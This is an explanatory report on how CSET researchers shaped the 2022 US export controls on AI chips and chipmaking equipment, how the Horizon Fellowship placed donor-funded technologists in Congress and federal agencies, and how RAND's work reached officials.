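On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. Several people who had proposed controls on those machines at CSET were working in the White House by then and helped write the rules. Probably no other American policy can be traced more convincingly to the move to Washington. The case is fairly strong for the controls on machines but weaker for those on chips, because CSET had advised letting Chinese companies keep buying the chips.

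### Why control chips?

Export controls require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. In *AI Chips*, an April 2020 CSET report, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for these controls, leaving hardware as the better target. Training a leading system could take a month of computing and cost $100 million. The same work on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more, so a developer without good chips would fall behind even with a perfect copy of its rivals' software.

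The number of chips matters as well as their quality. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. A developer short of chips can therefore make up some of the difference by training for longer.

Few companies can make the necessary equipment. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, found that firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90% of the market for chipmaking machines. Supply was most concentrated in lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML sold them. Only ASML and Nikon,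 of Japan, sold the next best kind, called immersion machines.

Chipmakers name each generation of chips by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Leading AI chips were at 16 nanometres or below. Khan expected China's factories to end up at 90 nanometres at best without either kind of lithography machine, and he thought China very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. Some of his reasoning came from Oxford, including a forthcoming paper by Dafoe and Ding that he cited to explain why depending on a few foreign suppliers is a strategic weakness.

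### What did CSET recommend?

Khan published two companion papers in January 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* reviewed the stages of production and assessed where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* proposed how to use that leverage.

Under his plan, the allies would first try to stop China from building more advanced factories by withholding machines, design software, photomasks (which carry the pattern of a chip) and photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings that receive it). If that failed or proved politically impossible, they could try to slow China's chip designers instead. If either step worked, China would still have to import its best chips, and the allies could decide which Chinese buyers got them.

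Khan wanted those imports to continue. He advised refusing chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms that worked with the military, but allowing sales for peaceful commercial use. American and allied chipmakers earned hundreds of billions of dollars a year from private Chinese buyers, while Beijing spent roughly $15 billion a year subsidising its own industry. He warned that a broad ban on chips could "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry.

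He also worked out what different cut-offs would cost. A ban on machines for making chips of 45 nanometres and below would have covered a Chinese market of about $9.6 billion in 2021, and China was already developing some of those machines itself. At 16 nanometres and below, the market was only $1.1 billion, and China had no comprehensive effort to replace the foreign machines. Khan thought a cut-off at 28 or 16 nanometres would hold up better than one at 45. To win over companies and allied governments, he suggested giving affected firms research money equal to their lost gross margins.

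Under a proposal for AI governance, set out in a box less than a page long, sellers would report who in "countries of concern" was buying AI chips and how many. The allies could then cut off anyone they found developing AI for military use, or developing it so unsafely that it might start a "race to the bottom". This is the part of the paper closest to Open Philanthropy's original reasons for funding CSET.

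### How close were the rules?

According to technology experts cited in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson 2022), the October rules looked like the broadest export controls in a decade. The rules affected dozens of Chinese firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* describes the licences for chipmaking equipment and notes a gap for cloud computing, in which customers rent chips over the internet. A provision on "U.S. persons" alarmed many companies most. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose 2022) explains that it covered green-card holders as well as citizens.

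| CSET's advice in January 2021 | The rules of October 2022 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold advanced chipmaking machines from Chinese factories | Licences required for such machines | Close |
| Refuse licences by default, since officials who judge case by case usually approve | A presumption of denial | Close |
| Act with the other producing countries or not at all | The United States acted alone, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 | Poor |
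| Stop foreign technicians from servicing China's machines | Limits on the help US persons could give Chinese chipmakers | Similar aim, different tool |
| Let civilian customers buy advanced chips | The best AI chips barred from China | Opposite |
| Reach chips made abroad only narrowly, if allies won't cooperate | AI chips made abroad covered from the start | Same tool, used more widely |
| Vet large purchases of cloud computing | No control on Chinese firms' use of the cloud | Not adopted |

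The rules thus follow Khan on how to keep China from making advanced chips, but not on whether to sell it any. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis called the end of AI chip sales "a strangling" and considered it one of the biggest surprises.

### How did the ideas reach the White House?

O'Laughlin spoke to The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials and gives the fullest account of how the policy came about. By 2021, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Khan and Matheny had all moved from CSET to the Biden administration's National Security Council or Office of Science and Technology Policy. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on AI, joined them. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls who got the departments of Commerce, Defense,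 Energy and State to work together. Gregory Allen of CSIS said CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

Many of these interviewees were anonymous, and some had helped make the policy, so they had reason to remember it as well planned. But the staff moves are public record. They are also much stronger evidence than a citation, because an author who drafts the policy doesn't need to persuade an official to read the paper.

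CSET also advised the government through ordinary channels. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. The centre also sent a comment on chip supply chains to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules (CSET).

Khan had argued that the Dutch and Japanese would be more willing to control their machines if the United States put more "skin in the game" by controlling its own. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said that going first showed the allies "we had skin in the game". His reasoning was the same as Khan's, but the phrase is too common to prove that he got it from CSET.

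The timing limits how much Khan's main policy paper can have influenced the controls. It appeared in the month the presidential transition ended, and according to The Wire China, future officials were told to start work on equipment controls as early as that transition. Someone senior therefore already wanted the policy. Khan's earlier briefs may have helped persuade that person, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

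### Would it have happened anyway?

The first Trump administration laid much of the groundwork. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a list of firms that Americans may not supply without a licence. Suppliers got round this by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington regulate goods made anywhere with American technology. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China. In 2019, the year of Khan's first brief, the Dutch government declined to renew a licence to ship ASML's EUV machines there.

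Chhabra gave Trump's officials credit for this. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that "the shot was fired" with the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and ZTE, another telecoms company. McGuire likewise told The Wire China that his colleagues had seen that the supply chain had a chokepoint, and that Trump had shown that the legal tools to exploit it existed.

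Other advisers had similar ideas. The National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny sat, recommended controls in 2021. CNAS also called for the US and its allies to impose deeper controls on chipmaking equipment.

Events probably affected the timing of the controls more than their content. Biden had approved them by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow, and Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100, then its most powerful chip. In August China held large military exercises around Taiwan after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises had "clarified" the need to act quickly. That month the US government privately told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

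The policy's ambition also came from inside the government. The security commission had proposed staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Biden told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

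CSET's research can reasonably be credited with much of the detail behind the equipment controls: which machines mattered, which countries sold them and what a ban would cost. Some controls of this kind might well have been imposed without it, given what Trump's officials had already done.

The origin of the ban on AI chips is harder to trace. The ban came a month before ChatGPT, when few people outside the leading laboratories were confident that more computing would keep producing better systems, a point made in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. Within the White House, that confidence most likely came from people who had studied training costs at CSET. But they had published advice against a broad ban, so the ban can't have come from their papers. They went further in office than their published advice, and their reasons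 are not public. One reason may have been that Khan's distinction is hard to enforce, since an army can buy chips through a civilian company.

The United States also used the tools against Russia, which no one at CSET had planned. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the government shouldn't do to Russia what it was preparing to do to China. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia.

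### What happened to the controls after 2022?

Nvidia complied with the rules by designing slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that these offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (CSIS (2025)). In October 2023 the government banned their export to China too. Commerce had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip basically equivalent to the A800, but the White House and the other departments refused.

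Matheny, who was running RAND by then, told an internal meeting that month that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He was speaking to his own staff about RAND's work, so he was not an impartial judge of its influence.

The allies joined reluctantly. Japan announced equipment controls in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June (IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). American rules stayed stricter, including on whether a country's nationals could service machines already in China. Khan had warned that unilateral controls could send customers to foreign suppliers, but acting first seems to have sped up the negotiations, so on this point the officials' gamble turned out better than his warning suggested.

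In December 2024 the government restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and extended its controls over chipmaking machines made abroad. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued the AI diffusion rule, a framework for chip sales worldwide. Officials feared that China was buying chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass". The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, quoted in The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*, accepted limits on China but thought those on 120 other countries much harder to justify.

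Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had worked on the rule, told The Wire China that having more American chips abroad would mean more of them reaching China, but that tighter restrictions would leave more room for Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and approved large data centres in the Gulf. Toner told Wiblin that the Gulf deals could give enormous computing power to autocratic royal families with close ties to Chinese leaders, though she added that the terms were still provisional.

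The next dispute was over the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that earlier rules had left alone. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress think tank, urged the government to stop the shipments. Shortly afterwards Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the exports broke existing restrictions on supercomputers. Officials had probably made up their minds before the paper was published, so it probably didn't influence their decision.

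In August 2025 Trump reversed the H20 ban in return for 15% of the revenue. He also said he might allow a version of Nvidia's much stronger B300 with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Lennart Heim of RAND calculated that even a B300 at half strength would outperform the H100, which Biden had banned in 2022. Khan, by then out of government, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". Some members of Congress wanted tighter controls. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill the same month to give American customers priority for the best chips.

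The administration also used controls to bargain with China. In May 2025 it restricted chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July after Beijing resumed some sales. Khan had proposed a different bargain, relaxing the stricter controls if China ended its chip subsidies. But he had treated controls on design software as a backup, because they could hurt the American firms that sell it.

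Trump closed the National Security Council directorate that had shaped the controls under Biden, and many specialists left other agencies. "Imagine trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists," a former official told The Wire China. If CSET's influence came mainly through people in government jobs, it could lose much of that influence when they left, even while their rules remained in force.

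### Have the controls held China back?

The controls have reduced China's access to computing power, though less than their designers hoped. Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its revenue fell from 21% to 13%. Smuggling made up for some of the loss. In March 2025 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on the smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

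In 2023 SMIC made 7-nanometre chips for a new Huawei phone, and Chinese state media celebrated (CSIS). Many in Washington took this as a sign that the controls were failing. It was less surprising to readers of Khan, who had written in 2021 that denying China EUV machines would limit it to 7 nanometres. But he had also predicted that China's advanced capacity would freeze or shrink if the allies withheld immersion machines as well. SMIC instead advanced from 14 to 7 nanometres, though the Dutch and Japanese controls came too late to make this a fair test. Khan's forecast that China won't have competitive lithography within a decade runs until 2029.

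American officials disagreed about how many advanced chips China was making. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told legislators in June 2025 that China would make only about 200,000 that year, far fewer than it needed. Two months later David Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough to export.

Critics argue that the controls created the industry they were meant to prevent. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), a hostile piece in an opinion newsletter, puts Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips at $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei surely gained from losing its main competitor. But Beijing was subsidising chipmakers heavily before 2022 and would have favoured them anyway, so the revenue figures can't show how much of the growth came from the controls. They also don't measure the quality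 of the chips.

### Did the controls make AI safer?

The simplest argument that the research shaped the controls is that a Chinese laboratory with less computing power is less likely to be the first to train a dangerous model. Chips are also among the few inputs to AI that a government can count, and Khan's reporting scheme would have used such counts to find reckless developers.

The ban on AI chips undermined that second advantage. Khan's plan would have given Washington influence over Chinese AI because Chinese companies would still have needed American chips. A company that can't buy them legally has nothing to lose by ignoring American concerns about safety. It also has a strong reason to buy from smugglers or Huawei, whose customers American officials can't easily monitor.

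The controls also worsened relations between the two countries. China retaliated by restricting critical minerals, as Khan had warned it might, though he rated the danger from one of them, gallium, as only moderate. It is less clear whether the controls prevented talks on AI safety. Toner told Wiblin that the two governments were barely talking by 2025, but she also said that China had suspended nearly all talks after Pelosi's visit, two months before the October rules. American diplomats had also become sceptical after China broke a 2015 promise to stop stealing companies' trade secrets.

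The policy's supporters also disagreed about its purpose. Biden's officials said they were slowing China's military modernisation. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI action plan, called this "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thought the Chinese army would get the computing it needed with or without the H20 chip, and that the controls were really about commercial competition. CNAS (2024) included a related criticism that Biden had two conflicting aims, to change the balance of technological power and to avoid disrupting trade.

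Toner expressed a similar view in an interview in September 2025. She saw "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal, and a summary published with the interview says she considers the strategy "muddled". She had helped build the centre whose analysis preceded the controls, so she had little reason to belittle them.

Without an agreed goal, it is hard to say whether selling the H20 was a mistake. It was a mistake if the aim is the largest possible lead. If Ball is right about the Chinese army, the sales made little difference to military power. The aim Khan set out in 2021 was to keep China dependent on imported chips and watch who buys them. Under that aim, selling weaker chips to civilian companies makes some sense if someone checks the buyers, but by September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and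 licences.

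## How did researchers get jobs inside Congress and the agencies?

Some researchers took government posts directly, as Ben Buchanan, Jason Matheny and others from CSET did under Biden. That route mainly suited people who already had a reputation in Washington. An engineer or biologist without that reputation could apply for a policy fellowship, which funds or arranges a fixed-term position for an outside expert in a congressional office, agency or think tank. For people interested in AI, one of the main programmes since 2022 has been the Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy started and the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs.

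### Horizon's origins and growth

The idea came from CSET's trouble with hiring. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, led CSET's research on the AI workforce and helped recruit its staff in 2019. In *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023), he recalled people who knew the technology very well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people but had few programmes to send them to.

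Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy, which he knew as CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a trial. It set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said the foundation took no active part in screening, training or placing them. Horizon became a separate organisation after one round and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

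By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was adding 35 that year, its largest cohort, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. The total includes fellows at think tanks, so it overstates how many entered government. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also placed people in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House.

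Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, the main donors behind Open Philanthropy. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the Washington Examiner reported. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy technology donors, gave millions more. Smaller supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

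### From application to office

Applicants to the Horizon Fellowship need no policy experience. Horizon has looked for them among effective altruists and people in related communities. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* is a recruitment post on the LessWrong forum, and an effective altruism website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". University careers offices also advertise the fellowship, as Binghamton's did in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews and paid work tests, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's call for applications, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

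In April 2025, Horizon also started a Career Accelerator for people trying to move into the field. The second cohort had 45 participants. Horizon's *Program Director Career Accelerator*, another job advertisement, gives a target of 100 to 150 participants and more than $1 million in career grants a year. The accelerator could soon reach more people each year than the fellowship placed in its first four years.

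Training is one of three phases that successful applicants go through. It takes about ten weeks and is part-time and mostly online, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers, and hear from people who have worked there. For the 2026 cohort, training ran from January to March, according to Opportunity Desk, a listings site.

Horizon fellows then talk to possible hosts about what each side wants, and a placement goes ahead only if both agree.

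In the last phase, Horizon funds the fellow to work full-time for the host for one or two years. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the reverse. The office gets an expert without paying a salary, which is a large part of the appeal for a senator with a fixed staff budget.

Most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, and junior ones, mainly recent graduates, earned $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted pay high enough that people could afford to take the fellowship, but not so high that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. A notice at Rutgers lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 for fellows starting in 2027. The top of that range could attract the people he wanted to avoid, though Horizon had by then added a level for senior people.

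### What law allows it?

Politico reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. This is right for the agencies. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) says the act authorises temporary assignments between the federal government and states, universities and "other eligible organizations". An assignment can last two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by up to two more, according to the text of the law on the federal site GovInfo.

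It is doubtful that the 1970 act covers fellows in congressional offices. Its definition of a federal agency, also on GovInfo, names several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the offices of members or committees. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but it is not obvious that a senator's office would qualify. Fellows in those offices presumably serve under the House's and Senate's own rules. If so, tightening the act would change little for the fellows who help write bills.

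Agencies keep poor records of the people they borrow from outside organisations. Since 1997 each agency has decided for itself whether an organisation is eligible, and it no longer has to send the agreements to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), according to OPM's guidance. GAO, Congress's audit office, later found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on how agencies were using the programme.

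### What do fellows do?

According to an Open Philanthropy web page, fellows would draft legislation and teach members of Congress and colleagues about technology. In practice, the work depends on the host. One Horizon fellow helped run the health department's free Covid test and mask programme. Another, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether export controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Zwetsloot also mentioned fellows who worked on Russian biotechnology and on technology infrastructure in Africa.

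The fullest description of a fellow's year comes from TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists only in Congress. Victoria Houed, who applied in 2019, had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She worked on a bill to extend broadband to neglected areas and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She told Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that good ideas counted for less in Congress than seniority, leadership posts and committee seats. Fellows have none of these, so any influence they have must come through a member or senior aide who wants their advice.

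Many fellows stay in government after their fellowships end. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, and two fellows Horizon profiled for their work on export controls received offers to continue in government. About two-thirds of TechCongress's graduates go on to public service or nonprofits, according to its founder, Travis Moore. Houed went to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy. Donors fund a fellow's salary for only a year or two, but they may help choose who works in government for the next decade.

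### How does Horizon compare with older programmes?

Moore, a former House staffer, started TechCongress because he had not known enough to handle the growing number of technology questions. He copied a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill. Enough people gave up high salaries to work in congressional offices, though people in Silicon Valley had doubted that anyone would. The 2026 fellows were to advise on subjects from data privacy to energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

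| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Congress |
| Usual term | One or two years | One year |
| Placed by early 2026 | More than 80 | 140 |
| Fellows in the 2026 cohort | 35 | 15 |
| Subjects | Mostly AI and biotechnology | Technology in general |

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, also places scientists in Congress and the executive branch. Partner societies sponsor some of its posts, according to a guide by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, so a single cohort can have several sponsors.

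GovAI, the Oxford group that Allan Dafoe once led, now also has a fellowship in Washington. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a programme that ran from June to August, in which fellows did research under expert supervision. The programme prepares people for policy work but does not place them in government offices.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. The hosts included:

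- Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation.
- Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.
- The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.
- The departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.
- Think tanks, including RAND and CSET.

Politico relied on documents, interviews, biographies on Horizon's website, and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September. At least two Horizon fellows appeared in the photographs. Together, these sources are good evidence that the fellows were close to the people writing AI policy.

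There is much less evidence about what the fellows changed than about where they worked. Young's office told Politico that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at Senate Commerce had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises semiconductor factories and research. Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the senator's plan to license advanced AI.

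Some later coverage went further. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is too strong, because the programme listed its fellows' names and employers on a public website, though few people outside Washington would have known to look there.

### Was it a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He said they also shouldn't draft bills or brief legislators where their backers could gain. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

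Open Philanthropy, not the AI industry, was paying the salaries, but Politico found several links between the two. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Levine answered that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment into philanthropy.

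If those answers are accurate, the financial conflict was small. But Stretton's first rule applies whether or not anyone makes money. A foundation that wants the government to guard against AI catastrophes has a policy interest in a bill to license advanced AI, and a fellow whose salary it funds may be advising on that bill.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon doesn't pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. He added that the fellows disagree about existential risk. Horizon also says it refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. That rule would exclude a chip company hoping to defeat one export restriction, but not a foundation that wants officials to take a whole class of dangers more seriously, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy wanted.

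The denial that applicants are screened for their views on AI catastrophe is plausible, but a programme that recruits on LessWrong will still get many applicants who already worry about it. Recruiting through ordinary careers offices probably lowers their share. Hosts can also reject candidates during matching, so a senator who dislikes talk of extinction can choose someone else.

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that TechCongress and the AAAS fund fellows too. This shows that outside funding for congressional experts is accepted in Washington, but it is a weaker defence against the complaint about Horizon, that a donor with strong views on one subject paid for so many of the experts on it. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

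The critics had the stronger argument on disclosure. David Skaggs, a former congressman who wanted full disclosure, asked readers to imagine that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had a seemingly separate foundation paying for foreign-policy experts in Congress. An office could solve most of the problem by disclosing who pays its fellow whenever the fellow works on legislation.

### Did speculative risks crowd out present harms?

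Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian warned that talk of apocalypse would distract Congress from present harms. Raji told Politico that the network around Open Philanthropy had more money than the civil-rights groups and was "much more coordinated".

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, gave some support to this in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico article. He said that very few of the technology-funded groups that approached him asked for rules on facial recognition because of its bias. By his account, the lobbying was unbalanced. But it hadn't won him over, and he was noncommittal when Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, urged him to restrict open AI models.

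Other legislators focused on present harms. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said he was concerned about existential risks, but stressed the immediacy of AI already in use, such as software that sorts job applications. In September 2023 he attended a Capitol Hill briefing on civil rights that the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others organised. In 2025 Helen Toner still found fear of a machine takeover a niche concern in Congress. By mid-2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Congress was considering both a draft framework for frontier models and the GUARD Act, which would make chatbots verify users' ages.

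This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the charge. A weaker version could still be true, since a hearing on privacy that a committee never held leaves no record. Researchers could test it by comparing the bills and hearings of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The fellows' own work is mixed evidence, because at least one spent the fellowship on auditing AI tools for equity, which is close to what Raji wanted.

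Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed staff to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks" to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large biological threats "long predated" its first grant from the foundation in 2016, and that the foundation hadn't paid it to study existential risks. Both could be right, since a donor can push a center further in a direction it had already chosen. Other researchers would talk to Politico only anonymously because they feared losing funding from the same donors, though their fear doesn't prove that the donors punished criticism.

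Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that focusing on catastrophic risks didn't mean dismissing other research. He recalled that before Covid, people had derided the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative. The comparison is a fair warning against ignoring rare events, but it can't show that any particular prediction about AI is sound. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, like RAND's spokesman, thought Washington could handle both kinds of risk at once. But in the same article he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction".

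### Criticism from the right

In 2023, the critics had mostly worried that the fellows would help the leading AI companies. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, suggested instead that the fellows were serving the aims of effective altruists. Its examples were about limits on chip exports, which Nvidia opposed. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked on "supporting export controls", according to Horizon's profile of her.

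The Examiner's most prominent example was Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican whose bill would give American customers priority for the best chips. He had hosted a Horizon fellow, and while the fellow was there, his office drafted letters about Nvidia's business in China with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. Banks's office was therefore not alone in its concern about Nvidia, and it didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The profile from the House committee is firmer evidence that fellows have worked on policies many effective altruists favour, though it doesn't show whether the committee would have done the same without her.

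Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts decide what fellows work on. An unnamed source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and that a few had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. The Heritage Foundation, which was not sympathetic to the movement, had taken a Horizon fellow. In August 2026 Horizon ran a three-day recruitment workshop with the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, advertised in Harvard's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026).

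These ties may matter more now that senior officials have begun to attack effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". These officials can easily attack a fellowship whose founding donor is closely associated with the movement, and they also control many of the offices where fellows might work.

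A donor-funded placement programme in climate policy has already failed politically. A centre at New York University used money from Michael Bloomberg to pay for climate specialists in the offices of Democratic state attorneys general, some of whom were suing oil companies. It closed in August 2026 while Congress was examining its funding and operations, according to *Bloomberg-Backed Climate Group Paying Salaries of Democratic State AG Officials* (Catenacci, 2026). Horizon is less exposed to accusations of partisanship, since it has placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats.

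### Could Congress hire its own experts?

Zwetsloot has said he hopes fellowships like his will become unnecessary, because the government needs its own permanent experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly approves of the fellowships but asked Transformer why Congress borrows expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

Congress has partly rebuilt what it lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. The science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019 has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar called it "better than nothing". The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent would now cost about $100 million. That is a tiny part of the federal budget, but voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, and few members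 want to challenge that view.

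## How did RAND's work reach Congress and the White House?

RAND's work reached officials mostly through people those officials already knew. Jason Matheny came to RAND from the White House, and his researchers testified to Congress, circulated a draft licensing plan on Capitol Hill and helped with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Politico and RAND gave different accounts of how much the researchers contributed to the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the main thing that survived was testing that AI companies had voluntarily agreed to.

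### What RAND had that CSET lacked

Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021. He held three posts there at once, according to CSET, including deputy assistant to the president. Together they put him on the president's science and security staffs. In June 2022, RAND announced that he would become its sixth president on 5 July (RAND 2022). He still held the job in October 2026 (RAND 2026).

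CSET had shown that a new centre could recruit well and publish quickly, but RAND had access that takes decades to build. RAND runs four federally funded research and development centres, three sponsored by the Defense Department and one by the Department of Homeland Security. Their staff have more access to classified and proprietary information, officials and facilities than an ordinary contract allows. CSET's data team worked from public sources, which reveal little about matters such as which foreign intelligence services are trying to break into AI laboratories.

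Agencies had also long been used to buying research from RAND, and those relationships gave its opponents more to attack. In June 2022 Homeland Security gave RAND a contract, without competition, to plan research on misinformation. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later cited that contract in a letter to Matheny as evidence that RAND had helped the Biden administration censor Americans (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

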